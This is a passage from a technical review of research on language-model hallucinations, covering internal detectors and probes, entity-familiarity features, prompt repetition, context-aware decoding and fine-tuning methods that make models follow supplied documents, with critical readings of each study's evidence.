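Sun and colleagues also built a detector from the two scores. It adds up the knowledge scores of selected feed-forward layers and subtracts the context scores of selected copying heads:

$$H = \alpha \sum_{\ell \in F} P^{\ell} - \beta \sum_{(\ell,h) \in A} E^{\ell,h}$$

$F$ is the set of selected layers and $A$ is the set of selected heads. The researchers tune the positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on labeled data. One version works token by token, and another compares longer chunks of the response and document. The table gives the higher AUC of the two. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Dolly (AC) is a second set of tasks with accurate documents.

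| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, best other detector | Dolly (AC), ReDeEP | Dolly (AC), best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

ReDeEP did best throughout, but on RAGTruth its lead was small for both Llama 2 models. An AUC of 0.75 means a hallucinated response scores below a truthful one a quarter of the time, so the score can't reliably show what caused a single wrong answer.

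The detector's results give limited support to the explanation behind it. On RAGTruth with Llama 2 7B, adding the knowledge score to the context score raised the token version's result only from 0.723 to 0.733. On Dolly (AC) with Llama 3 8B, adding the context score to the knowledge score raised the chunk version's result only from 0.733 to 0.735. The best settings also varied, and for one test on Llama 3 8B the detector used 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few late layers add too much stored knowledge.

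The corrective method, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), uses the token-level detector while the model generates text and does not change the model's weights. If a token's hallucination score exceeds a threshold, AARF strengthens the selected copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward layers before the model chooses the token. It multiplied the heads' output by 5 and the layers' output by 0.2 on RAGTruth, and used gentler values of 2 and 0.5 on Dolly (AC).

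GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the unmodified models and judged which were more truthful. From these comparisons, Sun and colleagues conclude that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". No human raters confirmed GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o also judged only truthfulness, so an answer could win by leaving out difficult details. Similarly evasive answers are ineligible under FACTS Grounding.

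### Larger models and longer answers

These studies changed components only in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to all 31 of their models, up to Qwen3-32B. They measured the gap between the false and the remembered capital after each layer, using 500 prompts per condition. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

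This agrees with the late extraction that Jin and colleagues described in GPT-2 XL, and it suggests that the general order of events is similar in newer and larger models. It is weaker evidence about which parts of the model cause the choice, because the logit lens reads the model's activations without changing them. Earlier layers may also hold information about the choice in a form that the lens cannot decode, as the patching results for layers 12 to 16 of Llama 3.1 suggest.

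The prompts are a more serious limitation than model size. Ortu and colleagues kept only facts whose answer is a single token, and most of the other head experiments also use prompts that call for a short name right after a short false statement. A contract summary involves hundreds of tokens, and a model may copy one detail, recall the next and combine two others. RAGTruth's responses are closer to such summaries, but the evidence from them relies most on proxy scores.

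A reasoning model might recall a year from memory while it reasons, write it down and then copy it into the answer. Copying heads would then produce the year in the answer, even though it came from memory. To trace an error in that year, researchers would have to examine where it first appeared in the reasoning, not just where the model gives its answer.

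## Whether a model can tell that it lacks a fact

Benchmark scores can't show whether a model guesses out of habit or because it can't tell which facts it lacks. Researchers who looked inside models found a signal of missing knowledge, but it mainly reflects whether the model recognizes a name, and a model can recognize a name without having the fact the user wants.

### Features for known and unknown names

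In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked two sizes of Gemma 2, an open Google model, about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

They then examined the residual stream with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite the stream as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very long list. Many features respond to one recognizable kind of text. For each feature, the researchers calculated

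$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where the two terms are the shares of known and unknown entities on which the feature is active. To avoid features that work only for, say, athletes, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest. They chose a feature for unknown entities in the same way, with the sign reversed.

The best features were in the middle layers. The feature for unknown entities responded to slightly altered names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". It was also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training.

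To test whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues changed them in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent details about a nonexistent player.

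The changes were large, about twice the size of the residual stream, and they had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The labels are also imperfect, because the study would have counted a player as unknown if a model had stored facts about the player but failed to recall them. The WikiProfile results suggest that such failures are common for obscure subjects.

### Refusal as the default

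Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot. They built an approximation of the model in which readable features replace the neurons of the feed-forward layers and traced how these features influenced one another. They then changed the same features in the real model to see whether its answers changed as the tracing predicted.

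When the model had to complete a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, it wrote "Pickleball". In chat format, it apologized and wrote that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The tracing suggests that "can't answer" features are active by default in any chat, and that features for a known name or answer suppress them. "Michael Jordan" activates the suppressing features, so the model answers "Basketball". It refuses to answer about Michael Batkin because his name doesn't activate them.

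Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer the Jordan prompt, although the proposed mechanism predicts that it would. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by far more than their normal activity, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

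### A familiar name without the fact

This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to name a paper. Without any intervention, it also refused to name one by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, whose name did not activate those features.

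Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how well internal signals detect errors of this kind. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might answer Chicago because it has often seen Obama and Chicago mentioned together, a mistake they call an associated hallucination. They call a hallucination unassociated when the model knows little about the person and produces a plausible but wrong city.

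To sort the errors, they stopped the model from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They then trained probes to separate errors from correct answers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers $h$. In its simplest form, it estimates

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}}$$

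where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The table gives the AUC for three probes and two simpler signals, with 0.5 as chance.

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
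| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Some of this gap comes from the sorting method, which groups together errors that depend little on the subject's name, while correct answers usually depend on it a lot. This is most obvious for the attention probe, but the methods in the last two rows show the same pattern without using attention. Page views alone detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, so a probe with an AUC of 0.9 may largely be measuring how famous the subject is.

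Associated errors made up 16 percent of LLaMA's mistakes overall, but about 29 percent of its mistakes on the most-viewed subjects. A monitor based on these signals would therefore work worst on the subjects that users probably ask about most.

Training a model to abstain had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5 percent of those it had previously answered correctly. So on familiar subjects, the model was no more likely to refuse questions it had gotten wrong than ones it had gotten right.

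### Errors despite knowledge

A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may still have the correct answer, Honolulu, in its weights. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes errors a model makes because it lacks the knowledge from errors it makes despite having it, which the paper labels HK+. WikiProfile makes a similar distinction between encoding failures and recall failures.

HK+ errors appear under some prompts and not others, so a probe might learn to detect the prompt instead of the error. To check, *HACK* trained probes on errors from some kinds of prompt and tested them on errors from another. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, these probes performed within 5 percent of probes trained on the same kind of prompt used in the test. The errors seem to have something detectable in common across prompts, at least for this model and these questions.

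In 2025, Orgad and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues both published work on hidden knowledge, that is, on whether a probe of a model's internal states can pick the right answer more often than the model states it. Calderon and colleagues, who built WikiProfile, suggest the less striking interpretation that the right prompt may bring out facts that seem accessible only through a model's internals.

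In a related use of probes, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained one on simple true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals. Llama 3.1 8B then answered each trivia question in a set 20 times, and the probe accepted or rejected each answer. Overall, 55.3 percent of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of all the answers, and 64.1 percent of those it accepted were right. By these figures, it accepted 93 percent of the right answers but also 65 percent of the wrong ones.

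This improvement doesn't demonstrate hidden knowledge, because a probe that only recognized hard questions and rejected all 20 answers to each would also raise the share of right answers among those left. Ruling that out would require showing that the probe can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Probes on new questions

A probe that detects a question's topic or difficulty should become less accurate when the questions change. The evidence is mixed. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used trivia questions to train probes on six open models and kept only the most predictive neurons, fewer than one in a thousand. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 83.6 percent of the time on trivia, 72.0 percent on biomedical questions and 68.6 percent on Natural Questions. Classifiers using the same number of random neurons scored between 58 and 65 percent.

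The Gemma classifier scored 95.9 percent on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist. This fits the idea of a familiarity signal, since every name in that set is unfamiliar. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the selected neurons scored 43.1 percent on the invented questions, worse than random neurons.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The selected neurons again predicted errors, but the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Of the 22 selected in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the method had passed over. Switching off nine of the selected neurons reduced accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while switching off random neurons reduced it to 48.2 percent. If the selected neurons caused errors, we might expect accuracy to rise, but the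 study counts refusals as wrong, so some of the drop could come from the model declining to answer more often.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of probe on seven datasets. Performance fell clearly on a new dataset in the same format, and fell most when the format changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Probes that read raw hidden states did best on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on new data. Simpler measures, such as the probabilities of the most likely tokens, declined less. A developer can partly avoid this drop by training a probe on the intended task, since 128 to 256 labeled examples were often enough for useful results.

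### Whether the same signals detect faithfulness errors

Familiarity with a name should help little in detecting when a model has misread a text. A model that misreads the opening year in a history of the Sydney Harbour Bridge may know the bridge very well. But other signals, such as general uncertainty, could accompany both misreadings and errors about the world.

Internal states contain some information about faithfulness errors. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on many tasks and, where a detector needed training, trained it separately for each dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden-state probe called SAPLMA had an AUC of 0.81 for question answering, 0.78 for answers based on retrieved text and 0.67 for news summaries. Most other detectors were also weaker on summaries. This comparison of the two kinds of error is rough because several of the question-answering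 datasets supply a passage.

Scores on retrieved text can also be misleading. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) reexamined RAGTruth, the dataset used to test ReDeEP. Llama 2 7B's responses contained hallucinations in 86 percent of business descriptions, but in only 52 percent of answers to questions and 46 percent of summaries. A rule that flagged every business description and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 of ReDeEP's token version. Within the three tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58, so much of its overall score came from distinguishing the tasks.

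When Dubanowska and colleagues applied detectors tuned on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. But *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that its detector, also trained on RAGTruth, beat the model's own step-by-step judgment on two other datasets. Both findings can be true if that judgment was poor, since Dubanowska and colleagues compared their detectors with chance.

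Bao and colleagues came closest to testing transfer between the two kinds of error. They applied probes trained on true and false statements, without any documents, to answers about supplied passages and to summaries of BBC articles. The probes generally did better than chance, and they concluded that the probes generalize to truthfulness grounded in a text. That conclusion is too strong for the data, because in the passage questions the supported answer is normally also true of the world, so a probe could do well without using the passage.

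The summaries have a different problem, which is that even the ones Bao and colleagues used as truthful examples often contain unsupported material. Those were the journalists' summaries that came with the articles, while the false examples were summaries that annotators had marked as hallucinated. Maynez and colleagues found the unsupported material in the journalists' summaries when they made those annotations. The probes may therefore have been distinguishing true additions from false ones, or journalists' writing from machine-generated text.

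Gao and colleagues' interventions suggest that one kind of error can become more common as the other becomes less common. Strengthening the neurons that predicted wrong trivia answers generally made models follow FaithEval's false texts more often. The paper treats this as excessive compliance, but FaithEval scores it as faithfulness.

A detector can also succeed without showing that the model registered its own mistake. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a probe detects unsupported statements from the internal states of a separate model that reads the finished text. The probe could be a useful monitor, but it shows only that the reading model's internal states can reveal the error.

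None of these studies trained a probe on a model's own closed-book errors and then tested it on statements where support and truth differ. Altered documents, such as the bridge history that gives 1934, would allow such a test. If the probe flagged the supported but false answer 1934, it would be tracking truth, and developers would need a separate detector for faithfulness. If it instead flagged the true but unsupported answer 1932, the two kinds of error would share an internal signal, and one monitor might cover both. If it flagged neither, the result would be harder to interpret, because probes often fail on new data even when the kind of error is the same. Before drawing a conclusion from that result, researchers would have to show that the probe still worked on new closed-book questions in a similar format.

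## Rereading the text and giving it more weight

Internal signals may indicate that an answer is wrong, but they don't correct it. The simplest remedies change only the prompt, by repeating some or all of it or by asking the model to copy the relevant passage before answering. Other methods change the model's predictions or its weights so that the text has more influence on the answer. All of these methods target faithfulness errors, and most don't help with knowledge errors, because there is no text to use.

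### Why a second copy can help

When a language model processes a token, its attention heads can use only that token and earlier ones. Suppose a history of the Sydney Harbour Bridge mentions an opening in 1932 and a repair in 1934, and the user's question about the opening comes after it. The model processes both years before the question, so its calculations at those positions can't depend on what the user wants to know.

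If the software sends the whole prompt twice, the second copy of the document comes after the first copy of the question. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, token $i$ can attend to $i$ positions, including its own. The same token in the second copy can attend to $n+i$ positions, including the whole first copy. When the model processes "1932" for the second time, it can therefore attend to the question.

When a question comes at the end of a prompt, the model can already attend to the whole document, so repeating the text adds no information. Repetition does change how the model processes the document's words. Putting the question before the document has part of the same effect and requires no extra computation.

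### Which tasks gained

In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) repeated only the question, placing the second copy after the words "Read the question again:". They called the method Re2 and tested it on 14 sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, mostly with two early OpenAI models. Re2 raised the older model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 19.5 to 24.8 percent when the model answered directly and from 59.0 to 61.6 percent when it reasoned step by step.

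ChatGPT improved in 71 percent of the experiments. In one of the others, its accuracy on algebra problems fell by 4.3 points. Accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then declined. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model given many copies may start repeating the question instead of answering it.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the entire prompt in tests of seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they told the models not to reason, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the repeated words rather than the extra length.

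The largest gain was in finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3 to 97.3 percent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved more when the answer options came before the question, which fits the explanation based on reading order.

The researchers designed two of the tasks, including the list of names, to show the method's benefits. These tasks account for 14 of the 70 comparisons, so at least 33 of the 47 wins came from the other 56. The threshold for a win was lenient, but if the method had no real effect, that threshold would produce only three or four wins and about as many losses.

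When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition improved results in five comparisons, worsened them in one and made no clear difference in 22. Chance alone could produce one or two of the improvements, so any remaining benefit is small. This is only indirect evidence about models trained to reason, because the test used a written instruction to prompt the reasoning.

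Reasoning models may gain little from rereading because they already repeat much of the prompt themselves. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured this on long math problems. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, 20.0 to 43.7 percent of the three-token sequences in the models' written reasoning also appeared in the prompt. At 64,000 tokens, the figure for Qwen-3.5-Plus was 70.8 percent. The paper treats this much copying as a fault and describes training models to copy less.

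Neither repetition study graded summaries or answers about documents, so their results don't show directly that repetition reduces faithfulness errors. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) did test answers to questions with passages, repeating the question three or five times for five models. Open-book accuracy changed by at most three points, and no difference was statistically significant. Placing the question both before and after the passage didn't help either, although the model could then use the question while processing the passage. But they never repeated the passage, and on one of the three datasets most models already scored above 90 percent.

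Repeating a document also repeats its mistakes. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that repeated assertions in the context can change a model's answer, though the effect differs between models. A second copy of a document that gives the wrong year, 1934, might therefore make some models more likely to accept it.

Repeating a short prompt adds almost no time, because models process input tokens in parallel and the answers don't get longer. But repetition slowed the Claude models on long prompts. A 32,000-token contract would take up 64,000 tokens when repeated, which is more than some models could accept.

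### Quoting before answering

In quote-first prompting, the user asks the model to copy the passages relevant to the question and then answer from them. In the bridge example, the model would first copy the sentence about the opening. This puts the evidence immediately before the answer, and a simple program can check whether the quotation appears word for word in the document.

The studies of repetition don't test this technique, so the main reason to expect it to help is how it works. It should help most with errors that disappear when a tester supplies only the relevant passage, because it has the model select that passage itself. It may add less for reasoning models that already copy from the prompt, although copying half a document is very different from picking out one sentence.

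A genuine quotation can still lead to a wrong answer. The model may quote a sentence that contains both 1932 and 1934 and pick the wrong year, or quote a 2016 wage to answer a question about 2015. Asking for quotations may also lead a model to offer the closest passage when the document has no answer, so the prompt should say that "no relevant passage" is an acceptable reply.

### Questions with no text to reread

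Rereading can't supply a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the weights. It might help a model recall a stored fact if rereading the question clarifies what the user is asking for. Shaier and colleagues tested this closed-book on 500 questions from each dataset. The table shows accuracy when the question appeared once and when it appeared five times.

| Model | HotPotQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
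|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42% → 43% | 49% → 49% | 42% → 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% → 49% | 55% → 55% | 47% → 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% → 30% | 31% → 33% | 38% → 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% → 34% | 42% → 41% | 34% → 33% |
| Phi-4 | 34% → 36% | 37% → 41% | 35% → 34% |

The average rose by only 0.9 points, from 39.6 to 40.5 percent. Llama's six-point gain on HotPotQA is the largest, but the study made so many comparisons that chance could easily produce one gap of that size.

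Some of the other tests also used questions without a text. With Re2, ChatGPT's direct answers improved from 62.4 to 67.0 percent on questions that require combining everyday facts, but fell from 85.4 to 83.2 percent on hard school science questions. Prompt repetition helped with science and general knowledge questions, mainly when the answer options came before the question. This suggests that the models improved by reading the question better rather than by recalling more facts.

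Thinking longer helped models recall stored facts in the WikiProfile tests, but it differs from rereading because it adds new text, while a repeated prompt contains only words the model has already processed. A test of rereading should therefore keep the amount of reasoning the same. Otherwise, researchers may mistake the benefits of thinking for benefits of repetition.

### Context-aware decoding

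Changing the prompt leaves the model free to prefer its memory. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed changing its predictions instead. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the text and favors the tokens that the text made more likely. If $c$ is the text, $x$ is the question and $y$ is a possible next token, the new probability is

$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y \mid c, x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

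Both runs also include the answer written so far, which the formula leaves out for simplicity. The same rule in terms of logits, the scores behind the probabilities, is

$$\tilde p(y) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid c,x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and larger values give the text more weight.

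Suppose the bridge document correctly gives 1932 but the model has memorized 1934. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented, and each year counts as one token.

| Next token | With the document | Without it | New probability, α = 0.5 | New probability, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 40% | 10% | 61.8% | 79.5% |
| 1934 | 50% | 80% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
| Another token | 10% | 10% | 7.7% | 5.0% |

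With $\alpha$ at 1, the unscaled value for 1932 is $0.4^2/0.1 = 1.6$, for 1934 it is $0.5^2/0.8 = 0.31$, and for the other token it is 0.1. Dividing each by the sum of the three values gives the last column. The document raised the probability of 1932 from 10 to 40 percent, and the method amplifies that increase enough to change the answer from 1934 to 1932.

The same calculation can make a misreading worse. Suppose the model has learned the correct date, 1932, and without the document gives it a probability of 60 percent and 1934 only 10 percent. The document mentions the 1934 repair, and the model confuses the two dates, so with the document it gives 1934 a probability of 50 percent and 1932 only 40 percent. Context-aware decoding with $\alpha$ at 1 raises 1934 to 89 percent. The method amplifies any change the document causes, including a mistaken one, so the question is worth asking closed-book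 before choosing this remedy.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, Longpre and colleagues' set of altered Natural Questions passages. LLaMA 30B gave the altered passage's answer 9.6 percent of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7 percent with the new method. On the unaltered passages, its accuracy rose from 23.8 to 34.0 percent. For news summaries, an automatic score of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

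FLAN-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, already used the passages well and gained less. The larger version improved from 73.0 to 77.1 percent on the altered passages but fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent on the originals. Shi and colleagues point out that FLAN-T5's training included the original dataset. The drop may also mean that a model that already uses a passage well gains little from giving it more weight.

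### Boosting the words in the source

Context-aware decoding compares two predictions at every step. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, use a simpler rule, which adds a bonus to the logit of every token that appears in the source:

$$\tilde l(w) = l(w) + \delta \quad \text{if } w \text{ appears in the source}$$

In the static version, the bonus $\delta$ is fixed. The context-aware version increases the bonus when the document changes the model's next-token predictions a lot. The token-aware version also gives a larger share of the bonus to tokens that receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

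A bonus of 1 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7. In the first bridge example, that would raise the probability of 1932 from 40 to 64 percent if the document did not mention 1934. If both years appear in the document, the static version boosts them equally and can't correct a mix-up between them. It also wouldn't do much about a phrase such as "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which misuses material from the source.

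The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. AdaCAD is a variant of context-aware decoding that adjusts $\alpha$ according to how much the text changes the model's predictions. The passages in NQ-Synth agree with what the model learned, while those in NQ-Swap contradict it.

| Method | CNN/DM summaries, consistency | XSum summaries, consistency | NQ-Synth, accuracy | NQ-Swap, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
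| Context-aware decoding | 94.6 | 45.8 | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 87.7 | 42.8 | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| Boosting, static | 95.2 | 66.3 | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| Boosting, context-aware | 97.2 | 66.9 | 73.1% | 34.9% |
| Boosting, token-aware | 94.3 | 55.3 | 73.4% | 32.4% |

Boosting did well on summaries and on passages that agreed with the model's memory, but badly on passages that contradicted it. This is probably because it raises the scores of the source's words without lowering the score of the remembered answer. In the first bridge example, context-aware decoding with $\alpha$ at 1 multiplies the odds of 1932 over 1934 by 6.4. Unlike a fixed bonus, this factor grows as the model's memory of 1934 gets stronger.

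The fixed bonus did about as well as the two more elaborate versions, so the additional calculations may add little. The main results also leave out ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much boosting improves on the unmodified model. Human raters judged token-aware boosting more faithful than AdaCAD, scoring it 4.31 against 4.03 out of 5. But half of the rated examples came from NQ-Swap, where AdaCAD was far more accurate on all three models, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the ratings and accuracy results differ.

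### A small model trained to follow the text

Methods that run a model twice take about twice as long. *SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) avoids this by adapting speculative decoding, a standard technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This is faster than having the large model generate them one at a time.

The researchers trained the small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on about 36,000 pairs of answers, one faithful to a text and one not. Half of the pairs came from ConFiQA, a set of questions with counterfactual contexts. For the other half, the researchers altered faithful answers by swapping names, changing numbers or reversing relationships. The small model thus learned to prefer answers that match the text over plausible alternatives.

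While the large model, Qwen3-14B, is writing, SFAD calculates how far the two models disagree and multiplies this by the small model's certainty. If the result is below a threshold, ordinary speculative decoding continues. Above it, SFAD raises the large model's logits toward the small model's:

$$z^{*} = z_{\text{large}} + \lambda \cdot \max(0,\; z_{\text{small}} - z_{\text{large}})$$

Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the disagreement. The correction applies only to tokens that are plausible under the small model, and it never lowers a score.

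| Method, on Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PopQA | TofuEval, faithfulness | Time on the question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 53.9% | 41.8% | 78.2% | 59.8 | 1.00 |
| Context-aware decoding | 41.4% | 39.5% | 71.3% | 83.2 | 2.00 |
| AdaCAD | 82.1% | 45.6% | 77.4% | 85.1 | 2.15 |
| SFAD | 85.1% | 52.2% | 86.4% | 87.5 | 0.82 |

SFAD had the best scores and was the fastest. It scored 91.3 percent on GSM8K, against 91.4 for ordinary decoding, so it did not noticeably harm mathematical reasoning. Plain context-aware decoding improved meeting summaries but lowered accuracy on all three question sets, which supports the concern raised by the FLAN-T5 result.

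The gains on TriviaQA are surprisingly large for methods that leave the large model's weights unchanged. The scoring requires an exact match, so part of the improvement may come from answers with fewer extra words. Chen and colleagues could separate the effect of the decoding method from that of the training data by training Qwen3-14B itself on the same 36,000 pairs and running it normally.

The paper's headline speedup of 2.48 times comes from a separate test on 200 examples. On the question sets, SFAD was about 1.2 times as fast as ordinary decoding. The 200 examples came from one of the sources of SFAD's training data, so the faithfulness score on them may be higher than it would be on unfamiliar documents.

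### Suppressing feed-forward layers

If feed-forward layers hold much of a model's stored knowledge, weakening some of them might make the model rely more on the text. AARF does this only when its detector flags a token. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead switches off selected layers throughout the answer and then trains the model to use documents.

To choose which layers to suppress, ParamMute collected closed-book answers that Llama 3 8B gave at least three times out of five. It labeled an answer unfaithful if the answer contradicted an accurate document about the same question. In layers 20 to 29, a larger share of neurons was active for the unfaithful answers than for the others. ParamMute sets the output of the feed-forward parts to zero in the eight layers where this difference was largest.

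These labels mix up the two kinds of error. The model had produced the answers without seeing the documents, so they were knowledge errors, and the extra activity may reflect wrong memories more than ignored text. Suppressing the layers made the unfaithful answers less likely, which shows that the layers contribute to them. The paper reports in one place that the same change made faithful answers more likely, and in another that it made them slightly less likely.

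The training step uses 32,580 questions with documents. One part of it teaches the model to give the correct answer $y$ when it has the document $c$. The other part adds a penalty unless that answer is much more likely with the document than without it:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - \log P(y \mid x, c) + \log P(y \mid x)\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the required gap. The table averages results over six datasets in which the document was accurate and the model's closed-book answer was wrong.

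| Version of Llama 3 8B | Gave the document's answer | Gave the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Suppression only | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

After training, suppression barely changed how often the model gave the document's answer, though it slightly reduced remembered answers. Suppression alone looks nearly as good in the table, but it raised the model's perplexity on the correct answers from 7 to 47, even when the document was present. Higher perplexity means that a model assigns a text lower probability, so the suppressed model assigned much lower probability to correct answers that were in the document.

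### Training on counterfactual examples

Developers can also train a model on altered documents, so that it can answer correctly only by following the text. Knowledge-aware fine-tuning, or KAFT, mixes such documents with accurate ones. Huang and colleagues compared it with their own method and with ordinary fine-tuning, which used only the original documents. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on ConFiQA, where the text contradicts well-known facts. The first figure in each cell is how often the model gave the text's answer, and the second is how often it gave the remembered one.

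| Training | Single questions | Multi-step questions | Several conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% / 38.5% | 14.9% / 25.0% | 4.5% / 13.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% / 5.0% | 61.4% / 13.5% | 62.0% / 9.5% |
| KAFT | 82.0% / 5.6% | 63.7% / 13.6% | 67.3% / 10.0% |
| ParamMute | 81.2% / 3.7% | 63.1% / 12.8% | 65.2% / 9.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on accurate documents. KAFT's counterfactual examples added two to five points. The untrained model often gave neither answer (at least 82 percent of the time in cases with several conflicts), so some of the gain may come from learning the expected form of answer.

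### What a stronger push toward the text costs

ConFiQA's texts are false, so KAFT's 82.0 percent on single questions, up from 26.2 percent before training, is also the rate at which the trained model repeated a false statement. Similarly, a method that scores well on NQ-Swap makes a model more likely to repeat what a false document says. In the reverse case, Bi and colleagues found that methods that favored stored knowledge made Llama 2 follow its context less.

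Whether the change is worthwhile again depends on $q$, the probability that a document is right when it contradicts the model's memory. If the memory were right whenever the document was wrong, and the ConFiQA rates carried over, KAFT would increase the number of true answers when

$$(0.820 - 0.262)\,q > (0.385 - 0.056)(1-q)$$

This holds when $q$ is above about 37 percent. A system that reads a company's carefully maintained policy documents would be well above that level, while one that reads anonymous web pages on disputed subjects might not be. The real threshold could differ, because a model may respond differently to a true correction than to an invented falsehood.

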